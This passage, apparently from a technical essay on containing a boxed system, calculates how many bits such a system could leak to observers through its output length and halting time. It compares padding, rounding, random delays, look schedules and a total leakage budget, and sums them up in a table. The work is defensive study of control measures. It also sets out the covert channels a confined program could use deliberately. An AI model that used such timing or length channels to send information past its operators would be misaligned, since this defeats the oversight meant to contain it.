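get through without a single error, where ⌊L/w⌋ means L/w rounded down.

Suppose an output has at most 1,000 characters and the operator adds between 0 and 99 blanks at random. The system can write only multiples of 100 characters, from 0 to 1,000. An observer who sees a length of 347 then knows that the system wrote 300. There are eleven choices, so the system can still send about 3.5 bits. Rounding every length up to a multiple of 100 also leaves eleven distinguishable lengths and adds about as many blanks on average.

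Random padding can match rounding for one output, but only if all 100 amounts are equally likely. If half of the outputs received no blanks, an observer who assumed that none did would infer the original length correctly half the time.

Repetition makes the difference much larger. If the operator sends the same answer to 1,000 people and pads each copy afresh, an observer who sees all the copies can take the shortest, which has a more than 99.99% chance of containing no blanks. The observer then learns the exact length, which carries almost 10 bits. With rounding, all 1,000 copies have the same size and the leak stays at 3.5 bits. Nikitin and colleagues left random padding out of their comparison partly because attackers can usually cancel it out over many observations. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* reports that researchers have built timing channels that work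 despite random delays.

Random delay is better justified in databases. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) calls a fixed running time "overkill" for a database that only has to hide whether one person's record is present. Running times need to look alike only for databases that differ in a single record, and a modest delay may be enough to hide that difference. A boxed system can choose any halting time within its budget, so a random delay that hid every choice would have to vary by about as much as the whole budget, and a fixed running time would then take no longer.

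Even a partial defence requires long delays. Reducing the leak from the 8,192-hour run to about 3.9 bits by adding a random whole number of hours would take 585 possible delays. The average delay would then be 292 hours, or about twelve days, even for a job that took one hour.

### A limit on the total

All these measures still leak some information in each run or series, so the operator needs a rule for when to stop. One rule is to set a limit on the total number of bits beforehand. Before each run, the operator subtracts log₂ of the number of possible views from the bits remaining, and does not start the run if the result is negative.

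If the total leak is capped at 40 bits, an operator who uses the doubling schedule can do ten runs, each leaking at most 3.9 bits, compared with three runs with hourly looks. The count has to include everything the operator sees. If the operator also decrypts a pass or a fail whenever a program has halted, each run has 14 × 2 + 1 = 29 possible views and can leak up to 4.9 bits, so the cap allows eight runs.

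If anyone else can see the remaining budget, the amount deducted for a run should not depend on what the program did. Otherwise that person could learn about the run from the remaining budget alone, as in the attack on the PINQ database. Deducting the same amount for every run also fixes the number of runs in advance, so nobody can learn anything from when the series ends.

An operator who keeps the balance private can make it last longer by charging less for the expected result. The charges are safe as long as 2^(−charge), summed over all possible views of a run, is at most 1. Suppose the operator deducts 0.1 bits when the program has halted by the first look. The operator must then deduct about 7.7 bits for each of the other 14 views, and may start a run only if at least that much remains. A balance of 40 bits allows more than 300 quick runs but only five slow ones.

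The limit still holds because these values multiply from one run to the next, and their products over all possible series of runs again add up to at most 1. No series is charged more than 40 bits, so each contributes at least 2⁻⁴⁰ to that sum, and there are at most 2⁴⁰ of them. The operator can change the schedule between runs in response to earlier results, provided that each new set of charges meets the same condition.

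The account does not settle how large the total should be, and it fails if a system gets a fresh balance after every restart.

The table compares the measures. Unless a row gives another number of runs, the stopping-time figures are for one run of up to 8,192 hours, and the length figures are for one output of up to a mebibyte.

| Measure | Bits leaked | Extra cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
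| Fixed budget and fixed output size | None beyond the decrypted answer | Every run and output costs the maximum | The operator sets the limits beforehand |
| Hourly looks | 13.0 | Less than an hour per run | Nobody learns the exact step of the halt |
| Doubling schedule | 3.9 | Less than the job's own time, after the first hour | Same as for hourly looks |
| Random delay of 0 to 584 hours | At least 3.9 | 292 hours per run on average | Every delay is equally likely, and observers cannot average it out |
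| Power-of-two sizes | 4.6 | Less than 100% more space | The operator decrypts only the size class |
| Padmé | 8.6 | Less than 12% more space | Same as for power-of-two sizes |
| Predictive mitigation, 1,000 runs of up to 24 hours | 43 in total | One slow run can slow all later ones | Predictions use only public information |
| Two buckets, 1,000 runs | 1,000 in total for a deliberate sender, about 20 for a blinded key | Each result waits for the end of its bucket | The lower figure needs an innocent program and blinding |
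| Leakage limit | The chosen total | Work stops when the balance runs out | The operator counts every view and every related system |
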